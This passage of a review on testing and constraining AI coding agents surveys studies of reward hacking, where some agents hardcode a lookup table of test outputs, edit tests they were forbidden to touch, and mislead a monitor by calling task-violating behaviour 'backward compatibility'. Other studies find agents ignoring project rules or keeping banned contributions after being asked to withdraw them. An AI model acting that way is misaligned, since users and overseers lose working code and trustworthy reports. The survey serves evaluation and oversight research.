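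Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test may do all three in one query. The written specification requires such combinations to work, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. The researchers measure how much higher the pass rate is on the visible tests than on the held-out tests.

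They tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models, in about 2,000 runs. Every model could score close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the system. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version, the 90th-percentile gap (the gap that only one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly, though (*R*² = 0.21).

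The gap was also larger for weaker models, those with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Strong and weak models scored almost the same on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Even the strongest models had a gap. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested.

In the most blatant case, a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method kept the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

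Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they accept that the database agent wasn't deliberately cheating. An agent that honestly tries to build the whole system but finds the combinations too hard will also show a gap. The experiment had no comparison group that worked without visible tests, so we can't tell how much of the gap those tests caused. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only passing tests has little reason to assume a large program works.

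More searching and more tests didn't reliably close the gap, which persisted through the later steps of the search and grew in several settings. An earlier study by the same team found a clearer trend when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. Many changes made a piece of code faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with an isolated improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. When the agent reviewed its own work for such exploits whenever its score improved, the rate of false improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on these tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

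Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9. But it increased the gap for the C compiler by 25 points and made almost no difference on several other tasks. According to the researchers, these tests help an agent that could have built the combinations but had no reason to, and can widen the gap if the combinations are too hard for the agent.

The SpecBench paper also examines a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built, under human supervision, against a suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The suite had tested only whether valid code ran correctly. The rule "the compiler must reject every invalid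 program" would have covered the invalid ones.

### Tests that contradict the specification

If no correct program can pass the tests, *p* is zero and every program that passes is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation on purpose by altering tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the written task. In one task, the correct count of certain integers between 10 and 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks contain two tests that contradict each other. The prompt instructed the model to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so any pass showed that the model had violated these instructions.

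GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected output was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single function. Some models edited the tests even though this was prohibited. Such edits accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. For example, GPT-5 created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so it could match two different strings at once.

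How often models cheated on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which prohibited changing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification "and pass all tests", and the next left out those words. With either version, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The third asked the model to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the model that if it found a flawed test, it should stop and explain the problem, and not shape the code to pass. This reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The prompt had no significant effect on performance on the original tasks.

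The strict prompt had much less effect in real codebases. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 55% and 50% of the time. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for human attention worked better for OpenAI's models. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped Opus 4.1 much less.

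Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding them almost eliminated cheating, but the models solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and prevented edits, though a model could still write special cases for the inputs it saw. Users can't rely on another model to catch the remaining cheating. Claude models acting as monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. Opus 4.1 fooled one monitor by calling behaviour that contradicted the task "backward compatibility".

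### Newer models

All the models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. More recent evidence covers more kinds of shortcuts, including looking up the answer. *The Verification Horizon* classifies the shortcuts that a Qwen model took during training on tasks like those in SWE-bench. Visible-test overfitting means writing code specific to the visible tests, such as a check for a sample input or a file name used in a test. Test-oracle tampering means changing what counts as correct, by weakening an assertion, skipping a test or updating an expected output. A separate category covers changes to the software that runs the tests.

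An automated review found overfitting in 30% of runs and test-oracle tampering in 3.7%. Of the runs with overfitting, 52% passed, as did 47% of those with tampering, compared with 60% of all runs. This may be because these behaviours were more common on tasks the model had trouble solving. The model copied a published fix in 4.3% of runs, and those passed more often than average (72%).

The Qwen team then penalised suspicious behaviour during training, mainly attempts to find the published fix. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed with such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it passed without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitoring system classified the passes, so any shortcut it missed would have counted as a pass without shortcuts.

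In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch and were told not to cheat. When the models had internet access, a panel of model judges still flagged the three stronger ones for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

Rates of cheating vary widely, even between models from one company. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports "unearned passes" on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in 2 of 104 tasks for GPT-5.1 Codex, 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. SWE-bench Pro's tests are hidden, so these passes probably come more from other shortcuts than from fitting to visible tests. But the figures suggest that cheating doesn't simply rise or fall as models become more capable, so users can't assume that a new model will behave like the previous one.

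Cheating also makes it hard to measure a model's capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose by an order of magnitude, to over 270 hours, if cheating counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left too little data for a usable estimate, and METR considered none of its figures robust.

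### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request, and its hidden tests come from the change that resolved it. The people who wrote those tests were checking one particular solution, so the tests may reject other correct ones.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after three experts had checked each one for such faults, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests, the description or both. OpenAI picked these problems because models often failed them, so the rate in the whole set is probably lower,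 but it is at least 16% (82 of 500).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct program didn't need. One task was to make a tool show Python type hints in its diagrams. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, the tests for a change to the SymPy mathematics library covered fixes for three bugs, but the description given to models mentioned only one.

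Tests that require details missing from the description can reward models whose training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the name from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so some of the passes must have been on broken tasks.

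Some of the faults made tasks easier to pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was low test coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass. A benchmark can therefore underestimate a model on some tasks and overestimate it on others, and you can't tell from a single pass rate which error is larger.

Faulty tests do more damage when they also serve as training rewards. The Qwen team points out that a test that rejects correct programs penalises the model for good work. In one of its examples, the test's expected message contains a spelling mistake, so only programs with the same mistake pass. Removing tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests improved the trained model on two of three SWE-bench versions and made little difference on the third.

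### The argument for proofs

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that no finite set of tests can fully solve the problem. They want benchmarks to include tasks in which the model must submit a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, would accept or reject the proof. Codex's lookup table would fail this check because nobody can prove that it compiles programs it doesn't contain.

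To show that this could work for real code, they formalised six bugs from projects in SWE-bench. The faulty code had passed each project's own tests, but the formal specification rejected it and accepted the corrected version. One bug was in a SymPy function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item of a list in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This makes no difference if the list is already sorted, but given [1, 0], the function accepted [1, 0], which moves nothing. The specification requires every rearrangement the function accepts to differ from the original list at every position.

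The six specifications had a median length of 28 lines. Amrollahi and colleagues selected them from about twenty attempts, and some of the attempts they left out relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the codebase. The examples also don't show that catching such bugs requires a proof, since a property-based test of the derangement rule would find the SymPy bug as soon as it ran on [1, 0].

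Amrollahi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write small functions in Lean and prove them correct or incorrect, with up to 50 attempts at each proof. Opus 4.6 wrote 202 programs that passed their tests and proved 30 of them correct. GPT-5.1 proved 36 of its 180 passing programs correct. Neither model proved any of its programs incorrect, and the researchers accept that most of the unproved ones are probably correct. The results therefore reflect how hard the models found it to write proofs, and give no evidence that the tests let incorrect programs through.

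One objection is the cost, especially since an expert must review each specification. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that benchmark developers write each specification once and can use it to evaluate every later model. They think developers can already afford to write 100 specifications for SWE-bench problems by hand, which would be enough for a reliable score. This argument is weaker for an ordinary user, who may need a specification for one program and has nobody to share the cost with.

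Scale is a harder problem. Nearly half of SWE-bench's tasks involve mathematical libraries, for which Lean already has many of the necessary definitions. But the researchers acknowledge that there are no usable tools yet for proving things about programs that span many files, change stored data or run several operations at once. Proofs also move the risk of gaming to the specification. A sound proof checker won't accept an invalid proof, but a model that helps write the specification can produce one that is easy to prove and leaves out what the user wanted.

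## Whether agents keep to the constraints they are given

An invariant written in prose protects the program only if the agent obeys it, and agents obey some instructions much more reliably than others.

### Context files in real projects

Voria and colleagues measured how often agents follow the instructions in context files. They used 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 repositories. They linked each commit to the version of the context file that applied at the time, and there were 621 such versions. The measurement had four steps:

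1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept 6,552 that were explicit, described something an agent could do, and left a trace in the project's files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because nothing in the finished files shows whether the agent ran it.
2. For each instruction, another model wrote ten scripts to check compliance. It also wrote ten pairs of artificial commits to test the scripts, with one compliant commit in each pair. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of these tests and another script largely agreed with it. They got a usable script for 4,123 instructions.
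3. They ran each script only on commits that touched the relevant kind of file. Otherwise, an instruction about Python names could count as followed in a commit that changed only a settings file. About half of the instructions had no relevant commit, which left 2,053.
4. For each of these, they calculated the share of relevant commits that complied.

Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some. The median instruction had only three relevant commits. About a quarter had just one, which limited their compliance to 0% or 100%. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% in either all of them or none. An agent that ignores an instruction once will therefore probably ignore it again.

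| Category | Instructions evaluated | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed debugging instructions even less often (21.9%), but there were only four such instructions. When the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence, the only significant difference between categories was that agents followed implementation details more often than testing instructions. Copilot's lead over Claude Code (66.0% against 52.2%) also remained. However, the two agents worked in different projects under different instructions, so this doesn't prove that Copilot is better at following instructions.

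These figures are rough. The researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they are. Many scripts also reported compliance when they found nothing to check, which makes agents look more compliant than they are if the filter lets an irrelevant commit through. The scripts also can't show why a commit complied, since an agent told to use camelCase names might have used them anyway.

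### Constraints on how a task is done

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined agents' recorded actions as well as their code, because finished files reveal little about how an agent worked. They gave agents 358 tasks from 23 repositories, each with a list of constraints. A typical list might require the agent to edit only the files in one directory, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting the work complete. Where possible, simple rules checked the constraints, for example by looking at which files had changed, and a language model judged the rest.

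The best of the 19 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the open-source agent Cline, met 70.1% of single constraints but completed the full checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. A large drop is expected because each task had about eight single constraints on average, and an agent that met each one independently with a probability of 0.7 would meet all eight only 6% of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because some tasks had short lists and failures tended to occur together.

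Although only 19.0% of results passed the checklist, some of the other 81% may have been acceptable. A result fails if the final report is missing a line, just as it does if a change breaks other people's code. It also fails if two constraints conflict and the agent correctly sacrifices the less important one. Some constraints may also have been impossible to meet, since five engineers who reviewed a sample rated only 94% of it feasible.

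Opus 4.8 still solved 43.6% of the tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it produced a working solution but missed something on the checklist. A user who looked only at the functional tests would not have noticed.

Agents had the most trouble with constraints on their conduct. Across 14 of the combinations, they met 41.0% of constraints on reporting, 50.1% on workflow, 55.7% on the use of tools and 56.6% on testing. They did better with constraints on which parts of the code to change (66.6%), on dangerous operations and security (68.7%), and on dependencies (72.4%), although the last two categories had only 49 constraints each. Zhu and colleagues point out that the constraints in these easier categories are often local prohibitions, which a cautious agent can satisfy by leaving things alone.

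### Adding a step and holding back

Prohibitions can be hard for agents to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) asked four agents to fix 106 issues in 49 open-source projects that regulate AI contributions. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks before submitting. Others ban AI contributions or reserve certain steps for a human. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the agents.

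| Rule | Without help | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

Part of the problem was that agents didn't look for the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, and 242 of the 248 violations in those runs came from agents that hadn't opened it. But agents also ignored a ban quoted in a file they loaded automatically, which a failure to look for the rules can't explain. GPT-5.5 was among the most compliant on disclosure and checks, yet it kept its contribution all 30 times a message told it that the project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw. The samples are small, with 25 to 30 valid runs for most figures and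 only nine or ten for the rule about leaving a step to a human.

A ban on contributing is unusual because an agent can obey it only by abandoning the user's task. ANCHOR's prohibitions, such as the one against editing outside one directory, leave the task possible. Most security rules do too, including the one for the document service, since an agent can write an export function without leaking Ana's budget.

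Agents may still follow such rules less often as a session gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to leave some things out of their replies and include others. After 25 turns, the susceptible models followed "include a five-digit incident ID" better than "no bullet points", although the researchers classed both as hard. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 43% to 23% by turn 16. The study reports results for each rule separately for only four of its 12 models, and Gemma showed almost no decline. If the pattern extends to code, it would be another reason to pair "no reply may contain any part of a document" with a required action, such as calling `require_reader`.

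### What each further constraint costs

Obeying constraints can also make the program worse. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the server side of web applications. They varied how much they prescribed about each server's structure but kept the requests it had to handle the same.

The experiment used four levels of specification, according to the blog AI Beat (2026). The lowest specified only behaviour, while the highest also prescribed an architecture, a database schema and the use of an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects. The score was the share of behavioural test assertions that passed, and capable configurations lost about 30 percentage points on average. According to the summary in Canedo's *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), the experiment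 covered 80 tasks, seven models and two agent programs. Dente and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the code that handles data, including incorrect database queries and misuse of the ORM.

In ANCHOR, by contrast, adding constraints raised the share of solved tasks by only 0.7 points on average. One likely reason is that most of its constraints concern the agent's conduct or which files it may edit, and Zhu and colleagues note that an agent can solve the task while ignoring them. A required ORM changes the program itself and adds code that can fail. Users who prescribe structure they don't need may therefore get more bugs.

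Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, fitted a curve to the effect of adding constraints. If a prompt contains *k* constraints, the average chance that a model meets any given one is

72.0% × 0.922<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

Each added constraint thus reduces the chance of meeting any given one by about 8% of its previous value. On this curve, the chance is 72% for a single constraint, about 41% for each of eight and about 29% for each of twelve. The chance of meeting all of them together falls much faster. Models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time and all twelve less than 2% of the time.

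In these tasks, models wrote short essays, not code, under constraints such as never using the letter "e", writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain words. Agents rarely face constraints like these, so the percentages don't carry over to programming. The 15 models also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.5 met every constraint at least half the time with up to six constraints, while 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

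Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so no particular combination of constraints explained the decline, and rearranging the constraints didn't help. Planning before writing had no effect either. Letting models correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more constraints.

Users could shorten their list of requirements by leaving out whatever the model will do anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models inferred 41.1% of unstated requirements. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to perform worse after the model or prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement didn't consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many instructions. Prompt optimisation that took the requirements into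 account improved performance by 4.8% on average.

It therefore makes sense to state the constraints that matter most and that the agent is unlikely to guess. A constraint that seems too obvious to state may still be worth checking automatically, in case the next model doesn't follow it.

### File size, conflicts and format

If extra constraints compete for the model's attention, long context files should reduce compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this prediction in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The context file told the agent to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment without being told to, and any model can understand the instruction, so a missing comment was a clear failure to follow it.

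McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around within it, and spread other material over several files. In some sessions, a second file contradicted the instruction by forbidding such comments inside functions. None of these changes had a detectable effect. For length and the contradiction, the data were 10 to 20 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker, because the experiment only failed to detect an effect.

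Compliance did decline within a session. Each further function that the agent wrote reduced the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent with a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) of adding the comment to its first function would have a 79% chance by the sixteenth. The actual decline was less regular: it was concentrated in the first three or four functions and appeared in two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. Compliance also differed by 26.2 points between the task of changing a sidebar and that of building an analytics page.

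These results are compatible with Vasileva's. Most of the instructions in a 500-line file may not affect the function the agent is writing, while twelve constraints on a short essay all apply to the same few sentences. The number of constraints that apply at once may matter more than the length of the file. McMillan also measured only one very simple instruction, and compliance with a rule that requires judgment could depend more on the rest of the file.

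Canedo kept the constraints the same and varied their format. Six models built a task-management service whose parts could communicate only through a shared event system. Each model received the design in five formats, including prose, diagrams and TypeScript interfaces (code that declares which functions each part must provide). Each model built the service three times per format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10.

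The best and worst formats differed by 0.17 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.92 for GPT-5, the two strongest models, and by 0.83 to 2.42 points for the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented only 33% of the required routes from the prose version but all of them from the TypeScript version. However, no format was best for every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got its lowest score with TypeScript. Three trials are too few to establish small differences between formats, since Sonnet's scores for one format varied by 2.25 points.

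Having a design at all mattered more than its format. Sonnet averaged 5.08 with only the functional requirements, compared with 8.42 with the prose design. It still implemented every route without a design, so the difference came mainly from the structure of the program. This is consistent with *Constraint decay*, because Canedo's score rewards following the design, while Dente and colleagues measured whether the program worked.

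### Reminders, hooks and build checks

The simplest way to keep an agent to an invariant is to repeat it when it becomes relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that inserts a short reminder just before the point where it would otherwise go wrong. Without reminders, the model follows an instruction to run the tests after every edit for the first few turns, but then stops following it. In early experiments, agents complied noticeably more when the reminder appeared as a user message than when it appeared as a system message.

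*ZORO* (2026) attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan and requires the agent to show how it enforced them. The user can inspect this evidence, but a model still produces it.

The study of contribution rules suggests that the timing and specificity of a reminder matter. A general reminder in AGENTS.md to follow the project's AI policy raised GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of running the required checks only from 4% to 8%, and quoting the rule had the same effect. A single message after the work, naming the rule the agent had broken, raised the rate to 100%. Yang, He and Zhou present such feedback as an upper limit on what a single automatic correction could achieve. Even after such a message, agents rarely withdrew a banned contribution.

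A hook can block an action without relying on the agent to comply. *YUL* (2026) explains that a hook is a user-defined command that the agent software runs at a fixed point in the loop, without the model having to call it. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, in which case the model receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result and can try again. A project that bans AI contributions could use a hook to block the command that submits them. For the document service, a hook could run the property-based test after every edit.

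Linters and build checks work in a similar way. A linter scans code for forbidden patterns, and a build check runs whenever someone builds the program or proposes a change. A check on the project's server applies to everyone's code, whichever agent wrote it, unlike a hook in one person's setup.

The most direct comparison of text with executable constraints comes from CodeSpec, a system that Canedo summarises. In CodeSpec, a model writes programs that check a design, for instance whether every required part exists and whether data flows between the parts as planned. The coding model receives the results while it works. On complex tasks, the pass rate was 71.8% with these checkers and 43.8% with specifications in text. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the checkers' results also showed the model what to fix, but a linter or test would help an agent in the same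 way in practice.

A database can enforce some constraints without the agent's cooperation. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra on writing database commands subject to six constraints. Each model wrote five commands for each constraint, with all six stated in the prompt. Four of the 60 commands had no protection at all. Others, when they would have broken a constraint, changed nothing and gave no error, so the program calling them might not notice the failure. For one constraint, stating the rules increased the average length of the command from 16 words to 153. If the database holds the constraint, it can reject an invalid change from any program, and nobody has to repeat the rule in each command.

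Models can do much of the work of writing these checks. *ContextCov* (2026) turns instructions in context files into checks on the commands an agent runs, the code it writes and the dependencies between parts of the program. Developers can review and edit the checks before using them, and the compiled ones run without a language model. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for each of 823 mandatory project rules. But a check can run and still be incorrect, as the faulty scripts in Voria and colleagues' study show.

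Some constraints are hard to check. *Checkstyle+* (2025) notes that a linter can only find violations that someone can express as a pattern. It can tell whether a class name starts with a capital letter, but not whether a variable's name is meaningful. Canedo's automatic checker also missed violations that did not appear in the list of files each part imported. In 11 of 90 trials it found no violations, but the model judging the code scored it 5 or less for following the constraints. In some of these programs, one part received another as an argument and called it directly, bypassing the event system.

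*TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from a user's corrections, checks simple requirements, such as a word limit, with ordinary code and uses a language model to check rules that need interpretation. If it can't validate a reliable check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent. It doesn't enforce ambiguous rules or show them to the agent.

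## Whether security instructions make generated code safer

An agent can obey a security instruction without making the program any safer, as in the `require_reader` example. Researchers test such instructions by comparing programs that agents write with and without them. They also have to check that the programs still work correctly. The results range from a large drop in reported flaws to no detectable benefit.

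### Four hundred web applications

Andročec's experiment showed the clearest benefit. It used 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an extra paragraph of mandatory security requirements. The prompts were otherwise identical. Andročec didn't repair or tidy any of the 400 applications.

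The security paragraph mostly names mechanisms: parameterised queries, password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2, secure cookies, security headers, and protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. It also requires a few outcomes, such as users being able to act only on their own resources.

A fixed set of scanners then examined each application's code, its dependencies (the third-party packages it uses) and its behaviour while running. After Andročec set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained.

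| | Without the security paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity advisories about dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

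Applications had 35% fewer findings with the paragraph than without it (95% interval 29% to 40%), and the reduction was similar for both agents. Most of the reduction was in missing security headers, weak cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. Every web application has these settings regardless of size, so they make up a smaller share of the possible flaws in a complex one. That may be why findings fell by 37–41% in the two simpler groups of applications and by 26–30% in the two more complex ones, although the experiment doesn't firmly establish this difference.

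None of the findings is a confirmed vulnerability. A scanner can detect a missing header, but it has no information about who may read which document, so it would probably miss the `export` function that leaks Ana's budget. The experiment is therefore good evidence about default settings but weak evidence about access rules. It also didn't include a comparison prompt with an equally long paragraph on another subject, so part of the effect could come from longer and more detailed instructions. Each agent built each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

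### Why the dependencies doubled

The agents treated many of the security requirements as features to build. One specification described only a page that greets visitors by the name they type. The page has no passwords, but the security version of the prompt still required password hashing and secure session cookies.

Andročec looked for the consequences in applications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Twenty of the 46 Node.js specifications described applications without users, accounts, roles or sessions, and these yielded 38 pairs of applications that Andročec could compare. Of the 38 applications generated with the security paragraph, 36 declared a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of the 38 generated without it.

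More packages bring more advisories (published warnings about a package's vulnerabilities). Across 86 pairs of Node.js applications, declared dependencies rose by a factor of 2.20 and high-severity advisories by a factor of 1.79. The average number of advisories per dependency hardly changed (0.366 without the paragraph, 0.371 with it), so the agents were choosing more packages rather than worse ones. All the high-severity advisories in the experiment concern Node.js, because the Python scanner doesn't rate severity and no scanner checked the PHP dependencies.

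Andročec concludes that the paragraph moves risk from configuration to dependencies and doesn't make the generated code worse. That is a fair judgment of the code, but a team maintaining the application must deal with the total number of advisories, not the rate per package. However, an advisory doesn't show that an attacker can reach the vulnerable code, and most of the new advisories concerned tools that compile a package during installation, not the package itself.

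Three packages accounted for all 220 advisories that Andročec traced to newly added dependencies: `bcrypt`, which hashes passwords, `sqlite3`, which connects to a database, and `connect-sqlite3`, which stores sessions. Alternatives such as `bcryptjs` and `better-sqlite3` provide the same functions without the compiling tools. Of the 79 applications that used packages of either kind, the 12 that used only the alternatives had no high-severity advisories, while the other 67 averaged 5.1. Andročec noticed this pattern after the experiment, and Claude Code built 11 of the 12 applications, so the pattern suggests a remedy but doesn't prove that it works. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, since it named bcrypt as an acceptable algorithm and the package of the same name brought in many of the advisories.

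Andročec advises requesting only the protections that suit the application, naming the packages to use, and auditing dependencies on every build. Wording the requirement as an outcome might also help. For example, an application without accounts already satisfies "no user can read another user's documents", so this rule gives an agent no reason to add a login page. Andročec didn't test such a prompt, but proposes a related experiment in which the agent must provide the same protections without adding any direct dependencies.

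### Adding features to existing projects

Andročec's agents started from scratch and chose every default themselves. In SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, agents add a feature to an existing project, which has 236,000 lines of code on average. The benchmark is built from 186 features with a history of vulnerabilities. Each has functional tests and an average of 3.5 security tests, which fail on the original vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. The researchers checked the security tests by hand and revised any that depended on how the original programmer had written the repair.

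SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks. It produced a working solution for 57.0% of the features but a working and secure one for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Across all 12 combinations of model and agent software, the share of features with a working and secure solution ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

One failure involved a function in Django, a Python web framework, that checks a password against the stored version. If an account had no usable password, the agent's function returned immediately, whereas the secure version runs a fake check so that it always takes about the same time. The timing difference lets an attacker find out which usernames exist. This breaks a rule that compares two runs, like the one for the search page discussed earlier, and a functional test that checks only the function's return value can't detect it.

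All of these agents had received a generic reminder to consider security. The reminder wasn't enough, but Zhao and colleagues report no results without it, so we can't tell whether it helped. They did compare it with the two CWE-based instructions described earlier, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
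| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses the CWE types | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the correct CWE type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Both instructions made working solutions more likely to be secure, but they also reduced the number that worked. Naming the correct type of weakness produced only six more working and secure solutions among the 186 features, and chance could explain much of that gain. Even with this hint, nearly three-quarters of the working solutions were insecure, so not knowing which weakness to look for was only part of the agent's difficulty.

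When the agent chose the types itself, it listed 7.2 per task, although most tasks had only one correct type. It identified only 56% of the correct types in working but insecure solutions and 67% in secure ones. Some solutions that had been working and secure with the generic reminder stopped working when the agent chose the types. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused on security at the expense of required behaviour. They tested these two instructions on only one model, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

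### Gaining security and losing function

The same trade-off appears with a much newer model. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote 48 functions, five times each, under two prompts. The first was an instruction to verify that the code compiled and behaved as specified. The second was a request for code that was both functional and secure, without mention of any particular weakness. Separate tests checked function and security.

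| Prompt | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
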